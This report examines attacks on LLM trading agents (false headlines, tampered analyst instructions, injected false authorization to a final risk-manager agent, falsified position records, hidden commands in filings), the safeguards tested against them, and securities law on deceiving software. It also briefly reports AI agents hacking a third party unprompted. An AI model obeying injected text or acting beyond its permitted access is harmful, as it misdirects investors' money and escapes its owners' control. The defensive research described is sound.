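No structure did best on every test. Majority voting almost completely stopped attempts to make GPT-4.1 sell, but it was the weakest structure against attempts to make it buy. On 45 percent of the days that counted for the "buy" test, at least one honest analyst already favored buying, so a single misled analyst could complete a majority. When the attacker reached two of the three analysts, the attacker's success rate rose to 69 percent.

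The structure with one decision agent most resembles Wang and Saxena's star, but it was often among the weaker ones. It did worst when the attacker tampered with the market analyst's instructions, which changed 56 to 62 percent of GPT-4.1's decisions. Someone who can only post news couldn't tamper with those instructions. The star also has an extra stage between its analysts and its trader, and Wang and Saxena used different models, texts and scoring. The two results are therefore compatible, but the star's 9 percent may not hold for similar designs.

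In most of these comparisons, a single agent was the easiest or nearly the easiest to mislead. When Na and colleagues tested "buy" attacks on GPT-4.1, the average success rate was 70 percent against a single agent and 29 to 48 percent against the four structures. For Qwen3, the averages were 88 percent against a single agent and 60 to 82 percent against the four structures.

An attacker who reaches the last agent in a chain can bypass all the others. When Na and colleagues added a false authorization to the input of a risk-manager agent that made the final decision, they got the trade they wanted 96 to 99 percent of the time. The final check should therefore be a rule that no text can change.

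### Carrying uncertainty forward

An analyst might describe the reported renewal as "unconfirmed, from one source", but later summaries can omit that qualification. Software can prevent this by storing the number of independent sources and the verification status in separate fields and passing them unchanged to the agent that decides how much to trade.

Wang and Saxena propose capping the change in a position in proportion to a trust score from 0 to 1. With a maximum order of $16,000 and a score of 0.2, the agent could trade at most $3,200. The score is hard to set because a model that judges a report from its wording may give a high score to any story with a named source and an urgent tone. Calculating the score from facts that the writer doesn't control, such as a match with an EDGAR filing, would be safer. None of these studies measured how well this works.

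An agent also has to keep track of uncertainty when it saves material to memory. According to Wang and Saxena's review, four published systems save material to disk and reuse it later without checking it. An agent that rightly ignored a rumor on Monday could then treat it as background knowledge on Thursday. Wang and Saxena recommend storing doubtful items separately until something confirms them.

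### Limiting the action

The last safeguard is ordinary code that checks each order against fixed rules, such as a maximum order size, whatever the model's reasons for trading. These checks don't verify the news, but they limit the damage a false report can do.

In Wang and Saxena's tests, false good news led the agent to place orders worth about $16,000. Combining this figure with the success rates for the single agent and the star gives a rough idea of what each safeguard could achieve:

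| Safeguards | Chance of a wrong trade | Order size | Average amount misdirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | $16,000 | $12,000 |
| Star structure | 9% | $16,000 | $1,440 |
| $2,000 cap | 75% | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| Both | 9% | $2,000 | $180 |

The last row assumes that the cap doesn't change how often the attack succeeds and that the star doesn't change how much the agent tries to trade. These amounts are not losses, since a stock that an agent buys by mistake may rise.

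The star and the cap have similar averages but carry different risks. With the star, an investor occasionally misdirects the full $16,000, while the cap limits each mistake to $2,000. The cap also doesn't depend on a test of eight stocks, or on knowing what kind of manipulation to expect. But it has to apply to the day's total, because otherwise an agent that reads eight versions of the same false story could place eight orders and misdirect $16,000. A cap also shrinks the trades the investor would have wanted.

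#### When the agent's own records are false

Limits on a trading agent must rely on the broker's records rather than the agent's own. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested attackers who had access to the operator's own system and could change its instructions, data tools or position records. Checking incoming news would not stop such attackers. The researchers compared an agent that chose its tools freely with one that followed a fixed sequence of steps. Each started with $5,000 and traded Nasdaq-100 stocks over a month of historical data.

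In one test, the fixed-sequence agent received a false record showing that it always held certain shares, so it kept selling them. Because the system allowed short selling, the agent built up a huge bet against rising stocks and lost 61 percent of its money. The other agent received a false record showing that it held none of a stock, so it kept buying more. Its return happened to rise from 7.8 to 9.8 percent, but it had much more money in a single stock. A position limit checked against the broker's records could have stopped both agents.

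Yan and colleagues also report that the fixed-sequence agent resisted fake news better. It earned 5.8 percent while reading fake news, but the paper gives no result for the same agent reading genuine news. In other tests without an attack, it earned only about 1 percent. Better evidence is that it never put more than 19 percent of its money into one stock, compared with 77 percent for the other agent. The fake news may have misled it just as easily, but with less money at risk.

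#### Limits when many agents trade at once

A limit that protects one investor can cause trouble when thousands use it. A stop-loss order sells a stock automatically once its price falls to a set level. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, when agents used stop-losses set at a 3 percent loss, the price fell by over 50 percent after 400 of the 450 shocks. Each round of sales pushed the price low enough to trigger the next. Rules that stopped an agent from trading but left it holding its shares did not have this effect.

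The most effective rule against the fake headline, apart from corroboration, was a ten-minute freeze on new orders whenever the price fell unusually fast. The software applied the freeze without using the model's output. With 400 agents, the freeze reduced the average price fall from about 9.6 to 1.1 percent. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks never started in 300 headline runs, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and the recent average price that sets the limits for a pause fell along with the current price.

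The freeze also interrupted normal trading. In an hour with no shock, 400 agents that followed Gemini's measured choices triggered it 2.4 times on average, compared with 0.6 times for DeepSeek's. When bad news was true, the freeze still helped investors in the simulation by keeping the agents from selling below the stock's new value. But the simulation included traders who always knew that value and pushed the price back towards it. In a real crisis, an investor whose agent stops trading could be left with a stock that keeps falling.

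### What developers and brokers require

To find out how many designs include such safeguards, Wang and Saxena screened 127 papers from 2023 to 2026 and rated the 15 trading systems they could assess in enough detail. None of the papers describes a system that both checks where news came from and compares it against other sources. Eight received partial credit for this, six for combining several opinions and two for using selected or simulated news. None describes a complete way to halt trading without waiting for the model.

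The ratings are based on what the papers describe, and a running system may have controls that its paper omits. The researchers checked the seven systems with public code and found that none enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. QuantAgent's public code lacks both the risk agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes. None of the seven can place an order by itself, and anyone who connects one to a brokerage account would also have to add the limits.

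Brokers mostly limit how much money an agent can use and what it is allowed to do. Interactive Brokers and Robinhood, for example, confine an autonomous agent to a separate pool of cash. Such rules limit how much a customer can lose when an agent acts on a false story, but they don't make the agent check whether the story is true. Another broker, Public, doesn't let customers set a spending cap.

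Regulators already require some controls on automated orders. As Wang and Saxena note, SEC Rule 15c3-5 makes brokers with direct market access block orders above preset credit or capital limits. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have a way to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. These rules mainly protect brokers and markets from orders that are too large or out of control. An agent that spends the $16,000 in a customer's account because of a false headline may not break any of them.

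## How securities law treats text aimed at machines

Someone who invents a false headline that an AI agent trades on has probably committed fraud, though the agent's trade may break no rule. US and European law ban lies meant to mislead investors, and neither exempts lies that only software reads. The law is much less clear when a company files true statements but arranges them so that a model will misjudge them.

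### What the rules require

In the United States, most securities fraud cases rely on Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It bans "any manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" that breaks an SEC rule and has a connection with the purchase or sale of a security. The main rule under it, Rule 10b-5, has three parts:

- Part (a) bans "any device, scheme, or artifice to defraud".
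- Part (b) bans untrue statements of material fact. It also bans half-truths, which leave out a material fact that readers need if the rest is not to mislead them.
- Part (c) bans any practice that "operates or would operate as a fraud or deceit upon any person".

The SEC must prove a false or misleading statement or a deceptive act, along with materiality, scienter, and a connection with trading. The Supreme Court held in Basic v. Levinson (1988) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. Scienter means intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, and lower courts also accept recklessness. Investors who sue for damages must also prove that they relied on the deception and that it caused their loss.

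Section 9(a) of the same Act deals with manipulation. Section 9(a)(2) bans a series of trades that creates active trading or moves a price "for the purpose of inducing the purchase or sale of such security by others". Section 9(a)(4) bans false or misleading statements about material facts, but it covers only brokers, dealers, and people who are buying or selling the security or offering to.

Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation is broader. It covers trades and "any other behaviour" likely to give "false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price. It also covers conduct that uses "a fictitious device or any other form of deception or contrivance" and is likely to affect a price. A separate paragraph covers spreading false information, including rumors.

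| Rule | Conduct | State of mind | Must the accused trade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | Misleading statements and deceptive schemes | Scienter | No |
| Section 9(a)(2) | Trades that create activity or move a price | Purpose of inducing others to trade | Yes |
| Section 9(a)(4) | Misleading statements of material fact | The same purpose, plus knowledge or reasonable grounds to know | Yes, or offer to, except brokers and dealers |
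| Article 12(1)(a) | Behavior that gives misleading signals or secures an artificial price | None stated | No |
| Article 12(1)(c) | Spreading false or misleading information | Knew or ought to have known | No |

A trader can break the European rule by creating an artificial price that lasts only briefly. Webster (2012), a justice of Norway's Supreme Court, describes a case in which a trader pushed a share's price down to 73 euros for one second and bought 4,350 shares. The price soon settled at 80.15 euros. The EU's Court of Justice held that the law then in force, which was worded similarly to the current rule, set no minimum duration for an artificial price.

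### An invented news report

Suppose somebody knowingly posts a false claim that police have arrested a manufacturer's chief executive, and trading agents sell the stock. Any investor would consider such an arrest important. The SEC sued on similar facts in 2000 over the Emulex hoax.

The main uncertainty is how the law treats an attacker who doesn't trade. In Wang and Saxena's scenario, the attacker only posts, and the agents place genuine orders of their own. The researchers argue that the resulting orders could resemble recognized forms of manipulation, such as distorting trading volume. But Section 9(a) would be a poor fit for an outsider who never trades. Rule 10b-5 fits better, because in SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur (1968) a federal appeals court held that a company's misleading press release could violate the rule even if the company wasn't trading. Article 12(1)(c) also doesn't require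 the person who spreads the information to trade.

Vague posts are harder to prosecute because a claim about market mood can sway an AI agent without stating any fact that anyone could prove false. A US court might dismiss such a claim as opinion unless the writer didn't believe it or it implied false facts. These posts may be easier to prosecute under the European ban on misleading signals.

Customers who sue for their losses must also prove that they relied on the lie. In Basic v. Levinson, the Supreme Court allowed reliance to be presumed if the lie was public and the stock traded in an efficient market, because the price would reflect the lie. A defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the lie didn't affect the price. If a false post misled one customer's agent but left the price unchanged, the customer would have to prove reliance directly, presumably by arguing that the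 agent's reliance counts as the customer's. The presumption may also fail for very small companies, whose shares are the most likely to move on false news but often don't trade in an efficient market.

### A true filing reworded for a better score

If the manufacturer changes "restructuring" to "project" but still reports the closure and its cost, it has made no false statement. Anyone suing under part (b) would need to show that the new wording turned the passage into a half-truth. Such a claim is more plausible when a company writes that a contract "ended" although the customer terminated it early.

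Materiality is also doubtful, because courts treat vague optimism as puffery, or boasting that investors know to ignore. In ECA v. JP Morgan Chase (2009), a federal appeals court found that a bank's statements praising its own integrity and risk management were "too general to cause a reasonable investor to rely upon them".

A sentiment model can raise a company's score for a boast, such as calling itself "resilient", and a fund may then buy the stock because of that score. An investor could argue that a word that reliably affects trading is important to investors, whatever a person would think of it. If many people now read filings through a chatbot, a reasonable investor might do so too.

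The counterargument seems stronger, at least for puffery. "Resilient" doesn't become a specific claim just because a program counts it. Boustanifar and Mansouri found that models interpret the same text differently, so a legal standard based on how software interprets text would depend on which model was popular when the company filed. Courts will probably keep asking what a reasonable person would find important, while accepting evidence about the tools such a person uses.

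Proof of scienter would depend on the company's records. Drafts scored with the LM dictionary would show that the company wanted a higher score, but not that it wanted to mislead investors. An email proposing to delete "terminated" so that funds wouldn't notice a lost contract would be much stronger evidence.

Removing cautious words can also create legal risk. US law protects companies from private lawsuits over many forecasts if the forecasts come with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. A company that cuts words such as "might" and "could" to sound confident to software could weaken this protection if it also cuts the warnings. The D&O Diary predicts that after a setback, plaintiffs' lawyers will search overly optimistic reports for places where the company's statements didn't match the facts, possibly with AI tools of their own.

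### Bad news placed where models overlook it

If a manufacturer reports the loss of its largest customer in a passage that models tend to skip, fraud is difficult to prove because the fact is still in the filing. Even omitting it might not have violated part (b) of Rule 10b-5. In Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate that part of the rule, though a half-truth can.

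The SEC or an investor could argue that the disclosure was buried too deeply to count. In Kas v. Financial General Bankshares (1986), a federal appeals court described this "buried facts" doctrine. A disclosure can be inadequate if a company hides a fact in a very long document, or scatters the details so that a reasonable shareholder can't see what they mean together. But the doctrine concerns human readers, so if a person who opened the relevant section would find the lost customer in its second paragraph, the company hasn't buried the fact under it, even if a small model misses it.

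The company's intent could be easier to prove than its deception. It might have tested twenty versions of the filing and chosen the one that made chatbots stop mentioning the customer. The SEC could present this as a scheme under part (a). The company would cite Santa Fe Industries v. Green (1977), in which the Supreme Court refused to apply Rule 10b-5 to allegedly unfair treatment of shareholders who had received all the relevant facts. Under current law, the company probably has the better argument, unless the new order would also mislead people.

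A company can break disclosure rules without committing fraud. Item 303 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of disclosure requirements, requires the MD&A to describe known trends or uncertainties reasonably likely to have a material effect on sales or income. The manufacturer therefore couldn't safely move its disclosure of the lost customer from the MD&A to a distant note.

### Hidden text in a filing

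Hidden text is the easiest of the company's tricks to challenge as deceptive, because the company gives investors' software text that the investors themselves don't see. Intent would also be fairly clear once investigators had ruled out an innocent cause.

Which part of the rule applies depends on what the hidden text contains. If the manufacturer hides a false statement that the customer has renewed, it has put an untrue statement into a public filing, and part (b) applies in the ordinary way. A hidden command to rate the company highly is neither true nor false, so parts (a) and (c), which cover deceptive schemes and practices, would fit better.

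Materiality would be contested. No human investor sees the command, and a well-trained model may ignore it. The SEC could answer that a reasonable investor would want to know that management was trying to rig the software used to assess the company. It also wouldn't have to prove that anyone relied on the text or lost money. Private investors would, and they would struggle if no model had obeyed it. (The Connecticut judge didn't need fraud law to sanction hidden text in a court filing.)

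One phrase in part (c) raises a more basic difficulty. The rule refers to deceit "upon any person", and software is not a person.

### Deceiving a machine

To deceive somebody usually means to make them believe something false. Before 2006, the prevailing view in English law was that nobody could deceive a machine, because a machine has no mind and so cannot believe anything. Someone who entered stolen card details into an automated system could therefore escape a charge of obtaining property by deception.

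The UK's Fraud Act 2006 removed most of this problem. Under section 2, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation to gain something or to cause someone else a loss or risk of loss. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone believed it. Under section 2(5), a person can make a representation by submitting it to "any system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications", whether or not a human is involved.

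A false headline written for trading agents would fit this section well. A hidden command such as "rate this company highly" fits less well, because the Act covers only representations about fact, law or somebody's state of mind, and the command makes none. Prosecutors might argue that the visible page falsely implies that the document contains nothing else.

#### Decoy orders in the United States

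US securities law has no equivalent of section 2(5), but courts have upheld convictions for tricking other people's trading software. Judge Kenneth Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, described one such scheme. In 2011 Coscia used a program to place a small order on one side of a commodities market and much larger orders on the other. The large orders made it look as if supply or demand had changed, which moved the price towards the small order. The program then canceled the large orders. Each round of buying and selling took about two-thirds of a second, and Coscia earned $1.4 million in about ten weeks.

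Spoofing is placing orders with the plan to cancel them before anyone can fill them. The designer of Coscia's trading program testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act like a decoy, which the designer took to mean provoking a reaction from other algorithms. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, traders filled 35.61 percent of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08 percent of his large ones.

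Coscia argued that the large orders were real, since other traders could accept them while they were open. The appeals court rejected this and upheld his convictions for spoofing and commodities fraud, along with his three-year prison sentence. It held that fraud under the statute doesn't require a false statement. Coscia deceived the market by placing orders he already intended to cancel.

The trial judge had told the jury that the scheme must be "capable of influencing the decision of the person to whom it is addressed". Coscia wanted a test based on a reasonable investor or trader. The appeals court approved the judge's wording and added that the scheme was material under either test, partly because witnesses had described how the large orders tricked trading algorithms.

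This reasoning would help a prosecutor in a hidden text case, since fraud wouldn't require a false statement and the reaction of software would count as evidence that a deception mattered. But the court didn't separately decide whether software can be deceived. It wrote of deceiving market participants, and people from the affected firms testified about their losses. Coscia's fraud conviction was also under 18 U.S.C. § 1348 rather than Rule 10b-5. Section 1348 is a criminal statute that also covers fraud and attempted fraud involving public companies' securities.

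Other judges have followed the same approach. In *United States of America v. James Vorley and Cedric Chanu*, Judge Tharp rejected the argument that wire fraud requires an express false statement. In August 2025, the Seventh Circuit, which had decided Coscia's case, rejected a challenge by three former JPMorgan traders, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*.

SEC v. Dorozhko (2009) suggests a possible limit to Rule 10b-5. A hacker had broken into a computer system to see a company's earnings before their release, and then traded on them. A federal appeals court said that pretending to be someone else to gain access would be deceptive, but that exploiting a weakness in the system's code might be theft without deception. A false statement in hidden text resembles impersonation, while moving bad news to the middle of a filing looks more like exploiting a weakness.

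#### The Norwegian day traders

Two Norwegians exploited such a weakness in 2007 and 2008, each without knowing about the other. They noticed that a trading program run by the firm Timber Hill changed its prices for certain stocks after every trade, however few shares it involved. Each would buy a fairly large block of shares from the program, raise its price through several small purchases, and then sell the shares back at the higher price. Prosecutors charged one with 42 of these episodes and the other with 30. Their gains before costs were 243,000 and 156,442 kroner.

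The trial court convicted both traders, an appeals court acquitted them, and in May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two. The Supreme Court of Norway's *Summaries* (2012) confirm that the conduct nevertheless fell within the wording of the country's ban on manipulation, and neither trader was acquitted on the ground that a program can't be misled. Webster, who wrote the leading opinion, found that the small purchases gave a misleading signal about demand and produced an artificial price, and the dissenting justices agreed.

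Webster relied instead, with some doubt, on an unwritten exception for conduct that lawmakers didn't mean to punish. Experts considered the traders' method generally accepted in the market. The two had traded openly and given no false information, and they were too small to do much harm. A firm might also decide that an imperfect program was worth its occasional losses, and Webster was reluctant to use criminal law to stop other investors from adapting to it.

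Justice Tønder, in dissent, saw no legitimate purpose in creating an artificial price solely to profit from it. A human trader would soon have noticed the losses and changed tactics, but the program repeated its mistake for months. Tønder thought the traders should have reported the flaw to the regulator.

Scholars cited in Webster's opinion also differ in emphasis. Bergo, a Norwegian legal scholar, argued that courts must exempt generally accepted trading techniques because the ban, read literally, covers plainly legitimate ones. Axelsen saw manipulation as essentially activity that misrepresents the real interest in buying or selling. Bergo's approach would protect a company that polishes its tone, as nearly all companies do. Axelsen's concern with false appearances is a better guide to fake news and hidden text.

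The majority's reasons wouldn't help a company that hides text, because it would not be acting openly. They give more support to a company that reorders true facts in a public filing, though the comparison is weaker if the victim is an ordinary customer using a broker's agent. Timber Hill was a professional firm that could correct its own program, while the customer may not know which model the agent uses.

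A court could treat the owner of a trading agent as the "person" in Rule 10b-5 without deciding whether a model believes anything. The owner has delegated a decision to the agent, and a false report sent to it costs the owner money much as a false report sent to a human employee would. This approach would avoid the objection that machines can't be deceived, which has some merit if deception requires belief. The argument is weaker if the text makes no false claim and only exploits a quirk of the model.

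Scienter is also a problem when software writes the report. A company might tell an AI drafting tool to make its report score as highly as possible, and the tool might add hidden text that no employee noticed. After OpenAI's agents hacked a third party without human instructions, Hall asked in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* what could replace scienter when no person is behind a financial crime. In the drafting example, the SEC might still prove recklessness if executives had seen warnings about the tool and filed its work unchecked.

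### What authorities have done

There appears to be no public securities enforcement case about text aimed at an LLM. In 2024 the SEC brought its first cases over exaggerated claims about AI, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions, but those concerned what the firms told people about their own use of AI. An investigation that ended without charges might never become public, so the absence of a case doesn't show that nobody has tried to influence an LLM with such text.

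In a letter to SEC Chairman Paul Atkins dated 23 June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and other members of Congress asked 13 questions about AI trading agents. One was whether the SEC had assessed the risk of agents acting on manipulated information, prompt injection attacks or social media rumors. Others concerned herding, limits on order size, and whether a broker keeps its usual duties when a customer connects somebody else's agent. The announcement lists eight signatories, all Democrats (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*, 2026).

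The lawmakers asked the SEC for answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a personal blog post, found no public reply by 13 August, and none seems to have appeared since. The SEC may have replied privately, and it had no legal duty to answer.

SEC Chairman Atkins has discussed AI in general terms. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026), he warned that an SEC too suspicious of novelty could stifle innovation. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*, he also said the agency would hold firms accountable for the outcomes of the AI tools they deploy and for telling investors how they use them. As elmerdata.ai points out, it is hard to say who deployed an agent when the broker provides the account, another company provides the model, and the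 customer connects the two.

Other regulators have also told firms that existing rules apply:

- FINRA, which oversees US brokers, reminded them in June 2024 that its rules cover generative AI like any other technology. In December 2025 it warned that AI agents might act without human approval or beyond their intended authority.
- ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, stated in May 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them.
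- The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones.

All of these statements predate the trading agents that brokers launched in 2026. They also mainly concern firms that use AI, so they offer little guidance on prosecuting someone who writes text to mislead an AI system.

### Shorter reports

The SEC's most concrete plans would change how much companies publish. On 5 May 2026 it proposed letting public companies file interim reports every six months instead of every quarter, according to a page on its website. In a speech published by Mondo Visione, the director of its Division of Corporation Finance also listed plans to reduce what Regulation S-K requires, including on executive pay. Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* reports that the pay proposal is on the agency's rulemaking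 agenda. Atkins has also considered cutting risk factors, according to Bloomberg Government.

SEC officials argue that long reports are costly to prepare and verify, and discourage companies from going public. More than 45 percent of the S&P 500 companies examined in a 2024 study by Deloitte and the University of Southern California had lengthened their risk sections in a year, according to Bloomberg Government. Bradford Levy replied that AI makes the campaign against long documents increasingly irrelevant. Andrew Behar, who runs the shareholder group As You Sow, accused the agency of trying to suppress information just when investors can process more of it.

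A model might be less likely to overlook the lost customer in a shorter report, but only if the SEC cuts the repetitive passages and keeps the disclosure about the customer. Less frequent reports could also make false news harder to check. Five months after a company's last report, an agent that reads an invented story about falling sales would have only old official figures to compare it with. Companies would still have to report certain major events within four business days, so the longer gap matters more for gradual changes than for an arrest or a takeover.

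### Tone and machine-readable data

In the article that The D&O Diary summarizes, Bar-Hava proposes that regulators treat tone as "a material disclosure element" and monitor companies' choice of words as closely as their choice of accounting methods. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, she adds that regulators could do this with existing powers by using her two AI scores when reviewing MD&As, examining reports on which models disagree, and encouraging companies to replace vague optimism with measurable indicators.

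Treating tone as material in itself would be a mistake on the present evidence. Materiality concerns whether information matters to an investor, and the same cheerful adjective can be justified in one report and misleading in another. Bar-Hava's manipulation score would also flag struggling companies too often, because poor results raise it. If the SEC published the score, companies could test their drafts against it, as they could with the LM dictionary.

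SEC staff could still use tone to decide which companies to question, and ask them which figures support an unusually upbeat MD&A. An honest company would spend some time answering, but wouldn't be accused of fraud. Bar-Hava's proposal for measurable indicators is the most useful of the set, because people and software can both check a number.

Machine-readable data makes such checks easier. A report to Congress by the SEC (2026) quotes the statutory definition, which requires a format that a computer can process easily without human help, "while ensuring no semantic meaning is lost". XBRL International's *The SEC tots up the value of tagged data* (2026) summarizes the report's review of research, which links tagged data to cheaper processing, more informative share prices and a smaller advantage for large investors over small ones. XBRL International promotes the tagging standard, so it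 has an interest in this conclusion, but the SEC did the review.

Tags would let an agent compare "our net result improved" with the actual loss, regardless of the adjectives around it. They would be less useful for revealing the lost customer, unless the SEC created a tag for major contracts and required companies to use it. Tags also can't show that a figure is true. The SEC scheduled a roundtable on "machine-understandable data" and its risks for 9 November, according to AiSeek's *SEC sets November 9 roundtable on machine-readable data and Super Intelligence* (2026), but a roundtable creates no new duties.

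A narrower rule could address hidden text without requiring the SEC to define manipulation or prove intent. It could require every word that software extracts from a filing to appear on the visible page, except the SEC's own tagging data. EDGAR already suspends filings with faulty fee data, so it could also run this check before accepting a report and let the company correct an innocent formatting error.
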